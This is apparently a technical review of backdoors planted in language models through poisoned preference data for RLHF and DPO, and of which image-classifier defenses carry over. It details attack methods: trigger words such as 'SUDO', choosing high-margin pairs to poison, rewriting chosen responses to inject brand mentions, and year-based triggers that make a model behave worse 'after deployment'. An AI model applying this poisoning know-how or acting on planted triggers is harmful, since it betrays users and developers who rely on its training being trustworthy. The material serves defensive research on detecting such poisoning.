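# Detecting backdoors planted through poisoned preference data: which image-model defenses carry over

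## Preference training, triggers and image-model defenses

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a link that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model between a pattern in the input, called the trigger, and a behavior the attacker wants. The model works normally on inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker who cannot modify the model directly can still plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means altering or adding training examples. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added.

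Researchers developed many of the backdoor attacks and most of the defenses on image classifiers. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025 and found that images were still the most common subject, with text drawing more attention only from 2022. Large language models learn from human judgments about which of two responses is better, a kind of data those classifiers never had. Developers increasingly outsource these judgments, as Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, so a malicious outside annotator can poison the data. Whether a defense designed for images can detect this poisoning depends on how preference training uses the data.

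### Learning from preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes the standard way to produce and use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune a language model on sample conversations. The model then writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one by a criterion such as harmlessness. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores.

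The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen response, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the reward. The formula sets the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Training looks for rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

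$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The loss is near zero when the margin is large and positive, 0.693 when it is zero, and about equal to the margin's absolute value when it is large and negative. Because the loss depends only on the margin, raising both rewards by the same amount doesn't change it, and this matters for backdoors.

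In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model under adjustment is the policy, $\pi_\theta$. A frozen copy of it from the start of this stage serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy so as to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

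The second term measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the policy could drift toward text on which the reward model was never accurate. Here, human labels reach the policy only through the reward model, so an annotator can mislabel the pairs but cannot label the responses that the policy writes later. Some form of reinforcement learning is now standard in the later training of language models, according to *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026).

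Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, starts from a known fact about the objective above, namely that for any reward function the best possible policy has the form

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward high-reward responses. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it cheaply. But take logarithms, solve for the reward, and the result is

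$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the term drops out of the margin. What remains is the implicit reward, which involves only the policy and the reference model:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

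The difference in the brackets is the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the response. DPO puts the implicit reward into the reward model's loss and trains the policy on it directly:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Anyone with both models can compute the implicit reward for any prompt and response, including pairs not used in training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement than reinforcement learning and more stable in training.

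For example, let β be 0.1, and suppose that after some training on honest data the log of the probability ratio is +12 for the chosen response of some pair and −8 for the rejected one. A log-ratio of +12 makes the whole response about 163,000 times as probable as before, but in a response of 100 tokens (the word pieces in which language models read and write), each token becomes only about 13% more probable on average. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 and 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8, so the margin is 2.0 and the loss is 0.127.

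Swapping the labels without changing the model makes the margin −2.0 and raises the loss to 2.127, about 17 times its original value. This increase is a strong signal of a swapped pair, and several detectors use it. Swapping also increases the pair's influence on the policy, because the gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by σ(−margin), which is 0.12 for the honest pair and 0.88 for the swapped one.

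The signal depends on which model scores the pairs and when. At the first step of DPO, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a loss of 0.693. As the policy trains on poisoned pairs, it learns to prefer the attacker's responses. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a Pythia-family model preferred the attacker's response on 6.5% of poisoned training pairs before DPO and 98.7% after one round. By then, the poisoned pairs may well have low losses, like the other pairs. The clear gap between losses of 0.127 and 2.127 applies to a clean scorer, meaning a reward model or policy trained only on trusted data.

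### From a patch on an image to a word in a prompt

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the classic image backdoor. They copied some of the training images for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and lit up one or a few pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the original images are always dark. They then gave the copies a label they chose and retrained the network. When they labeled every altered image of one digit as another digit, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network almost always classified the altered images as the second digit.

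Their better-known experiment used traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The poisoned network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. This figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

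Rando and Tramèr applied backdoor poisoning to preference data. Their attacker is an annotator who writes a prompt asking for something harmful, adds a secret trigger word such as "SUDO" at the end, and marks the more harmful of two responses as better. To simulate this in an existing dataset, they appended the trigger to some of the prompts and swapped the chosen and rejected responses without changing their text. If the attack works, the reward model ranks the harmless response higher on a plain prompt and the harmful response higher on the same prompt with the trigger. Reinforcement learning then has to transfer that reversal to the policy, so that a user who types the trigger gets harmful answers to requests the attacker never wrote. Pathmanathan and colleagues planted the same kind of backdoor through DPO (mostly with β = 0.1), which trains the policy directly on the swapped pairs.

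The two versions look alike, but their formulas give the trigger different effects. In a classifier, a patch can raise the score of "speed limit" by itself, whatever else the picture shows. In a preference pair, the trigger is in the prompt, which both responses share, so any amount it adds to both rewards cancels. Giving a high reward to every response to a prompt containing SUDO therefore has no effect on the loss. The backdoor is an interaction between the prompt and the response, in which the word changes which kind of response wins. An inspector who reads only the prompts will find an occasional odd word. The responses on their own are ones the model would have produced anyway, and a questionable choice between them looks much like ordinary human disagreement.

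### What image-model defenses inspect

Surveys classify the defenses differently. Abad and colleagues group them by the stage at which the defender intervenes, and separately by whether the method examines inputs, features inside the network or the network's parameters. *Backdoor Learning* (2020) uses narrower groups, including methods that filter training samples and methods that synthesize likely triggers. For someone choosing a defense to try on a language model, the practical difference is what the defender must have to use it, which gives four families.

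Some defenses inspect the training data for examples whose internal representation or loss differs from that of most others, and remove them before the final training run. Others screen each input to the trained model. STRIP, as *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes it, blends an incoming image with several clean ones and flags the image if the predictions hardly vary. A third group searches the trained model for a hidden trigger. For each class, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class. A fourth group prunes suspicious neurons or fine-tunes the network to try to remove the backdoor.

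Nearly 60% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed apply after training and 33% apply during it. Those that apply before training or combine stages make up less than 5% in total. Preference poisoning enters through the data, which a developer has before training begins, so the image literature offers few defenses for the stage when the developer could first act.

These methods are also less proven on images than their reported success suggests. For more than 73% of the defenses in the review, some or all of the main tests used small, simple benchmarks such as handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail pictures in ten classes. When Abad and colleagues ran a selection of defenses on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one kept the attack success rate low and the classifier usable. A method that fails on language models may therefore fail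 for reasons that have little to do with language.

### Assumptions that preference data breaks

Every defense needs assumptions about what an attack looks like. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows why. The researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in a training set and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to another picture then pushed the classifier toward "cat". The altered training pictures were plausible and correctly labeled, so it is hard to say what a detector should have flagged. Classifiers that nobody has attacked respond similarly to tennis balls: pasting one into a picture tends to change the prediction to "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without prior knowledge of the data or the attack, a trigger can't be distinguished from an ordinary feature.

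Preference data seems, if anything, more exposed to this difficulty. An honest annotator might favor the shorter response when a prompt contains the word "briefly" and the longer one otherwise. A word in the prompt then reverses the preference, just as a backdoor trigger would, but the developer wants the model to learn this behavior.

Image-model defenses assume a fixed set of classes, a single target class, a small trigger, and clean examples that look alike within their class. Only the small-trigger assumption holds for preference data, and only in part.

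The search in *Neural Cleanse* is feasible because a classifier has a fixed set of classes, perhaps ten or a thousand, and a defender can try each in turn. A language model can output any text, so a defender has no such list to try. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) notes that attackers of generative models have pursued aims as different as jailbreaking, slanted sentiment and exploitable code. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" are poor substitutes for classes because they describe how a response compares with its partner, and the same response could win one pair and lose another. DPO data also has no separate label to group by. Each record just lists the winner and then the loser, so a record with swapped responses has the same form as any other.

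The assumption that a backdoor has a single target class can fail even for images. *Neural Cleanse* flags a model when the patch for one class is much smaller than the median patch. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) observe in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* that if attackers target enough classes at once, the median drops and no class stands out. The preference backdoor of Rando and Tramèr has no target class. It is meant to make the model comply with any harmful request, so the successful output differs from prompt to prompt. A reward model is a little closer to a classifier because it outputs one number, but the backdoor shows in the order of two scores rather than the size of one.

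"SUDO" is a small trigger, and Rando and Tramèr found that even a single token could work. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) explains that small triggers help image defenders because, if a search finds a small pattern that reliably changes the classifier's output, that pattern probably resembles the real trigger. The search can adjust pixels in tiny steps, but it can't do this with text. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) stress that tokens are discrete and the number of combinations is vast. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers. Text triggers also don't have to be short. In *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) give examples ranging from a single dropped letter to an entire question rewritten in mock-Elizabethan English.

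Much of the data screening depends on the remaining assumption, that clean examples within a class are alike. The method in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) requires the average poisoned example to lie far from the average clean one, relative to the spread within each group. This is a reasonable expectation in a classifier, because the trigger alone is strong evidence for the target class, so training tends to amplify it in the network's inner layers. Clean images of one class, such as deer, also have a lot in common, whereas chosen responses vary widely, since a recipe, a refusal and a piece of computer code can each be the preferred response in its pair. Qi, Xie and colleagues showed in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) that the assumption can fail even for images, using attacks designed to blur the two groups.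 Pathmanathan and colleagues looked for the separation in language models with preference backdoors and did not find it.

### What the defender holds

A method can also fail to carry over because the defender lacks something the method requires. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes defenders who can inspect the training data from those who have only the model. Preference training has more parts, so there are more possible combinations of what a defender has access to.

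| Defender | Preference pairs | Reward model | Policy | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curator, before training | yes | not yet | not yet | the starting model |
| Developer using reinforcement learning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Developer using DPO | yes | none exists | yes | yes |
| Auditor of published weights | no | only if published | yes | only if published |
| Customer with query access | no | no | outputs only | no |

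These differences determine which detectors are possible. To compute an implicit reward, a defender needs the policy, the reference model and a pair to score. Reading activations, the numbers a network computes in its inner layers while it processes an input, requires the weights but not the training data. Someone who can only send queries has neither the weights nor the training data and must rely on the model's outputs.

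Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, consider most earlier work unrealistic because it gave the defender some knowledge of the trigger, a clean reference model or a trusted dataset. Their own defender has only the weights and an idea of what sort of bad behavior to worry about. Zeng and colleagues assume nearly the same in *BEEAR*, where the defender has the weights and examples of wanted and unwanted behavior, which can be written without knowing the attack. The criticism is fair for an outside auditor. It is weaker for a company checking its own training run, because the company would normally have kept the data and the starting model, although Hughes and colleagues mention that an attacker inside the company might have deleted the poisoned examples.

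Any of these defenders might also have a trusted subset or be able to make one. Abad and colleagues call a clean held-out set a standard assumption of the field, and Alex and colleagues use only 250 images. For preference data, the subset would consist of pairs whose prompts and labels come from people the defender has reason to trust, and its main use is to train or calibrate a clean scorer. Preference labels limit the accuracy of such a scorer in a way that image labels rarely do. The 7-billion-parameter reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained without any poison agreed with the annotators on 73% of clean test pairs, so it would have scored more than a quarter of the honest pairs as if their labels had been swapped.

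## The published attacks a detector has to face

That clean reward model's 73% agreement is also the baseline for Rando and Tramèr's attack, which lowers agreement whenever the prompt contains the trigger. They poisoned the "harmless" split of a preference dataset that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. Annotators ranked the two responses to each prompt they wrote, so a single dishonest worker could control both the prompt and the ranking. The split has 42,537 pairs, and 0.5% of that is about 212. Several later studies reuse this data, which makes their results easier to compare but means that much of the evidence comes from one collection of conversations.

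### A reward model that turns before the policy does

Rando and Tramèr trained reward models from the open Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). They then added the trigger to every prompt in a test set of about 2,200 pairs and counted how often each reward model still gave the higher score to the response people had preferred.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, plain prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, plain prompts | 13B, with trigger |
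|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Averaged over the two model sizes, 212 poisoned pairs cut accuracy on triggered prompts from 75% to 44%. A 7B model that reversed all its usual rankings would score about 26%, so the reversal is almost complete at a 5% poisoning rate. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger barely changes, even at a 10% poisoning rate.

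Getting the backdoor into the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data as getting it into the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B policies against the poisoned reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm). They collected responses to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored them with a clean reward model that was never shown the trigger. When 5% of the preference data was poisoned, the triggered responses turned harmful at both model sizes. Poisoning 3% was enough only if they ran PPO for two epochs (passes over the data) instead of one, or poisoned only prompts about a single topic, murder. The backdoor trained on murder prompts worked poorly on other topics.

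A higher poisoning rate helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its reversed rankings and by putting the trigger in more of the PPO prompts. The second effect occurs only because the experiment uses the same prompts for reward model training and PPO. If a developer wrote new prompts for PPO, presumably none would contain the trigger.

At poisoning rates between 0.5% and 4%, then, a developer can have a backdoored reward model and a policy that behaves well. A detector that checks only the policy's answers will pass such a training run, although at 3% a second epoch would have made the backdoor appear in those answers. The backdoor appears much earlier in the reward model. A defender could test for it by scoring the same pair of responses with and without a trigger and checking whether their order flips, but only if they already suspect a particular trigger.

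DPO leaves no separate reward model to examine, but the implicit reward could likewise show the poisoning even when the outputs don't. The DPO loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and the preferred response can gain a great deal by this measure while remaining too improbable for the model to write on its own. A defender with access to the weights may therefore learn more from scoring response pairs than from reading the model's answers.

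### Choosing which pairs to poison

Rando and Tramèr mostly poisoned pairs at random. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) compared this with a more selective attack in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, the preprint of their DPO study. The attacker first trains a clean policy on the whole dataset and computes every pair's margin, then poisons the pairs with the largest margins, which are the ones the clean model scores most decisively. The selected pairs are poisoned in the same way as in the random attack.

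The idea comes from the weight σ(−margin) that each pair has in the DPO gradient. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair with an honest margin of 5 raises its weight to 0.99, while a pair with a margin near zero stays at about 0.5. This doesn't fully explain the attack, because every margin is zero when DPO starts. A swapped pair's weight rises above 0.5 only to the extent that the policy has learned the honest preference from other pairs.

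Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same Anthropic split to train Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of responses to 200 test prompts from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it fully carries out the harmful request). They also measured how far a clean reward model's score dropped between the response to the plain prompt and the response to the triggered one. The table shows the results after five epochs, with random selection before the slash and selection by margin after it.

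| Poisoning rate | Llama 2, GPT-4 rating | Llama 2, reward drop | Mistral, reward drop | Gemma, reward drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 / 3.42 | 0.08 / 2.46 | 0.14 / 1.62 | −0.12 / 2.49 |
| 1% | 2.20 / 3.46 | 0.36 / 2.95 | 0.58 / 4.57 | 1.80 / 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.43 / 4.24 | 3.02 / 5.55 | 3.01 / 6.22 | 5.25 / 5.98 |
| 5% | 2.93 / 4.32 | 4.26 / 5.80 | 3.57 / 6.85 | 6.27 / 7.23 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs, if they are well chosen, does about as much damage as poisoning 4–5% at random. GPT-4's ratings of Llama 2 support this, at 3.42 for 0.5% selected pairs and 3.43 for 4% random pairs. Measured by reward, however, the selected pairs do less damage than the random ones on all three models, and less than half as much on Gemma. The claim is better supported for 1% selected pairs, which roughly match or beat 4% random pairs on every model. GPT-4's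 ratings are also noisy, since the figure for random poisoning falls from 3.43 to 2.93 as the rate rises from 4% to 5%.

An outside annotator could hardly carry out this attack, because selecting pairs by margin requires the whole dataset, a training run and the right model. Among the top 0.5% of pairs by margin, Mistral and Gemma had 22% in common, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. Selection by margin picks the pairs whose swap should conflict most with a clean scorer's ratings, while a random swap often hits a pair whose margin was small anyway. A detector that catches only the selected poison therefore misses random swaps, which are weaker but more likely to be used.

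The strength of the backdoor depends on more than the poisoning rate. Training for more epochs strengthened it, and so did lowering β, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. The trigger also matters a great deal. When the researchers swapped labels without adding a trigger, to try to make the model harmful in general, they had to poison about 25% of the data, even when they selected which pairs to poison.

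The abstract of Pathmanathan and colleagues' study says that attacks need to poison only 0.5% of the data for DPO but at least 4% for PPO, which makes DPO look much weaker than it is. Under random poisoning both needed about 4–5%, and at 10% they performed similarly after comparable training time. The difference seems to come from how the poisoned pairs are selected. Rando and Tramèr also tried poisoning the pairs with the largest reward differences, and at 0.5% this worked slightly worse on the reward model than random choice (49% accuracy on triggered prompts, compared with 42.5%). Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two-stage learning makes such targeted attacks less effective.

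Theoretical work partly points the other way. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many pairs an attacker must add to force a chosen policy on a simplified learner. The further that policy is from the reference model, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference, compared with reinforcement learning. But this result applies only loosely to triggers, because the attacker in the paper wants to dictate the whole policy, while a backdoor leaves most behavior unchanged.

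### Poison without a swapped label

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) include an attack in *PoisonBench* that, unlike all those above, doesn't swap the two responses. They used DPO to train 22 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on data poisoned in either of two ways.

Content injection makes the model mention a brand or a political subject when the trigger is present. The attacker adds the trigger to a prompt and has another language model rewrite the chosen response to include a mention of, for example, Tesla. The rewritten response keeps its "chosen" label. If the rewrite is smooth, a clean scorer will probably still rate it above the rejected response, so the pair won't have the large negative margin that exposes a swapped pair.

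Alignment deterioration swaps the preferred and rejected responses in a pair based on a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. It favors pairs whose responses are similar in overall quality, where a wrong label looks like an honest judgment on a close call. Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of the data for content injection and 5% for alignment deterioration.

Content injection is measured by how much more often a triggered model mentions the target than a clean model does. Averaged over four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. It also varied widely between targets within one model. For Llama-3-8B, it was 6 points for Tesla and 86 for Trump. Model size was a poor predictor of the increase. In the Qwen-2.5 family, it went from 8 points at 0.5B to 78 at 14B and back to 54 at 32B, while the larger Yi model was more resistant than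 the smaller one. Deterioration attacks had more consistent effects, reducing helpfulness in every model and barely changing honesty in many of them. A detector tested on one model and one target could thus look very good or useless, depending on which were chosen.

Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention frequency $f$ rises roughly in a straight line with the rate $r$. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, their fit is

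$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

With $r$ as a fraction, each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. At 3% the formula gives 4.5% of responses, close to the increase they measured. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change behavior substantially. But the formula gives a milder effect at the low end, with about one mention in 800 responses at 0.5% poison, against one in 1,650 with no poison. A formula of this kind also can't hold everywhere, since the corresponding fit for Trump, a looser one, gives a frequency of 189% at 3% poison. For detection, this means a lightly poisoned model may hardly ever show the behavior in sampled outputs, even though every poisoned pair is in the data.

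The backdoors in PoisonBench can also be activated by triggers that were not in the training data. Fu and colleagues added a line with the current year to every prompt, using 2022 or 2023 for clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 for the 3% that they poisoned. A separate reward model scored Llama-3-8B's helpfulness at about 63 for every year from 2020 to 2023 and at 27 for 2024 and 2025. The score stayed low for two years absent from the data, at 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. Qwen-1.5-14B's score dropped from 63 to between 18 and 19 for all four later years. Software version numbers also worked, though less sharply on Llama.

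A defender who searches such a model for the trigger could find a working string that never appeared in training, so matching it against the data would turn up nothing. A filter for unusual words wouldn't help either, since the clean prompts also contain a year. *GREAT* (2025) aims for the same kind of generalization with triggers based on emotion. Fu and colleagues call their result a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and differently once deployed. That seems too strong, because the model has learned that later dates go with worse answers, and the experiment doesn't test whether it represents anything about being in training.

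### Other losses and ordinary users

DPO is one of several losses for preference pairs, and switching to another has so far given little protection. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann applied Rando and Tramèr's attack to DPO, IPO, KTO and ORPO, and questioned the robustness of all four. Fu and colleagues compared five losses on Llama-2-7B under alignment deterioration. The targeted quality dropped by an average of 30 points for DPO and 28.6 for rDPO, a version designed for noisy labels. IPO had the smallest drop, 22.7 points, but its policy also differed most from the clean model on prompts without the trigger.

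The choice of loss matters for a detector based on implicit reward because ORPO and SimPO train without a reference model. A defender who kept the starting model can still compute the log-ratio between the trained and starting models, but training did not optimize that quantity.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who can only chat with the model and rate its answers. Because the attacker can't write the responses, they use prompts that the model answers falsely about half the time and upvote the false answers. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, mainly with KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the false claim 65% of the time, up from 5%. For fake financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%.

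Open-ended questions were harder to corrupt. The model adopted an insecure coding habit in 60% of its solutions, but with datasets of up to 5,000 examples it reverted to its earlier answers about the animal and the news. With DPO, the invented-animal attack succeeded on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO results as comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 65%.

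This attack has no planted trigger, because the topic itself sets off the false answer. The model also wrote every response in the data, so a search for foreign text or rare words would find little. The votes are the main evidence, and a record of who cast them might help more than any analysis of the text, because the attack depends on many coherent ratings from one source.

Hillel and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. A hundred examples of fake news among 10,000 clean ones still produced a 73% success rate on multiple-choice questions. Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, because two epochs at 3% gave a weaker backdoor than one epoch at 5%. But a second epoch repeats the same prompts, so their comparison doesn't show what adding distinct pairs would do. If the number matters more, a large dataset offers little protection and makes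 detection harder at a fixed false positive rate. At a 1% rate, a detector would flag 100 of those 10,000 clean examples to find at most 100 poisoned ones.

### Newer and larger models

Rando and Tramèr's 2023 experiments and Pathmanathan and colleagues' 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used the same Anthropic split but an ordinary English sentence as the trigger. DPO was no safer than in the earlier experiments. On Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning a random 1.5% of pairs gave an attack success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 2% gave 100%.

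Reinforcement learning was more resistant to the attack than it had been in 2023. With 5% of the reward model's pairs poisoned, attack success stayed near zero. It rose sharply only when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning that comes before preference training, and even then not on Qwen3 1.7B. In the original experiment, Rando and Tramèr had also included poisoned responses in supervised fine-tuning, for simplicity, but reported that the attack worked without them. The newer result limits how far that finding applies. The 5% threshold may apply only to an attacker with access to both stages.

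Poisoning both the supervised and preference data also made the attack more effective against DPO. On Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning 0.5% of the supervised refusal examples (about 22 of 4,500) and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100% success. Poisoning only the supervised data had no visible effect after clean DPO, and poisoning only 1% of the pairs gave less than 100% success. A developer who tests the effect of each dataset separately could therefore judge both safe.

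Preference poisoning also affects models that take images as input. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high attack success with 2% of the preference data poisoned through image changes too small to see. The poison is in the pixels, where image-model defenses were designed to find it. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model was more vulnerable than the 8-billion-parameter one on one task and less vulnerable on another.

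The largest model in the preference studies above has 32 billion parameters, and the evidence for much larger models comes from other kinds of backdoor. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters, but they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on instructions and outputs, so results on these models don't establish how well a detector would work on poisoned preference data. Hillel and colleagues tried their prompts on GPT-5, which gave the false answer 43% of the time. This shows that a user could get a stronger model to produce the false answers the attack needs, but it doesn't show what training on them would do.

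Training methods have also changed to include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores answers by an automatic rule, such as checking whether a result is correct, and needs no preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues therefore consider it essentially immune to preference poisoning. It is still vulnerable to other kinds of poisoning. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes jailbreak triggers planted with a small amount of bad training data.

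The older work still describes the mechanism well. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in pairs that contain a trigger teaches a DPO policy the attacker's preference, on both Llama 2 and Qwen3. The poisoning thresholds are much less reliable because they vary with the model, the target, the number of epochs and the data from earlier stages. A detector therefore shouldn't get credit for working "above 5%" as if that threshold were fixed.

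The 2023 policies were also crude. In the sample conversations that Rando and Tramèr published, the 7B policy trained with 1% poison answered three different harmful prompts with the same sentence, "Please don't do this." At 10%, policies of both sizes answered those prompts with three dots unless the trigger was present. The average harmlessness score did not reveal this, since an empty answer is harmless. A detector that separates triggered from plain prompts on such a policy may only be distinguishing stock replies from real ones, which would be much easier than finding a backdoor in a model that converses normally.

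## Screening the data for outliers in embeddings and gradients

A developer who holds the preference pairs can try to remove the poison before training the model that users will talk to. Image researchers have proposed several ways to find poisoned examples without a trusted dataset. Spectral signatures and activation clustering train a network on the suspect data and compare the examples' embeddings, which are the lists of activations they produce at one chosen layer. Gradient clustering compares how each example would change the network's parameters in a training step. All three methods look for examples that lie apart from the rest.

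### Spectral signatures

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The pictures labeled "bird" are then a mixture of many real birds and a few marked planes. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry separate the two groups as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including the poison.
2. Take the images with one label and record the embedding $R(x_i)$ of each, from a late layer.
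3. Subtract that label's average embedding $\hat R$ from each one and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Compute the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction in which these embeddings vary most.
5. Score each image by $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender thinks possible.

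After doing this for every label, the defender trains a new network on the remaining images. The method works if the direction of greatest variation separates planes from birds, which depends on the network amplifying the trigger. When the researchers applied the same steps to raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

Their main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. They added 250 or 500 mislabeled images, each with a small mark, to one class. The table shows some of the results.

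| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% |
| horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% |

The screen missed the most poison where the network had learned the backdoor least well, but the 57 poisoned images that remained were too few to plant the backdoor again. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%, even though the method discards many clean images. The defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so assuming at most 250 poisoned images means removing 375 images from each of the ten classes. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 images are clean, a false positive rate of 7%.

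### How far apart the groups must lie

The same paper gives a condition under which the separation is certain to work. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average embeddings of the clean and the poisoned examples, $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the group, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance within either set in any direction. The condition is

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

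If this condition holds, some cutoff along $v$ misses less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean ones.

The poisoned share is in the denominator because a small group adds little variance. Mixing the two sets increases the variance along the line between their averages by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2$. The rarer the poison, the further apart the two averages must be to pull $v$ toward that line.

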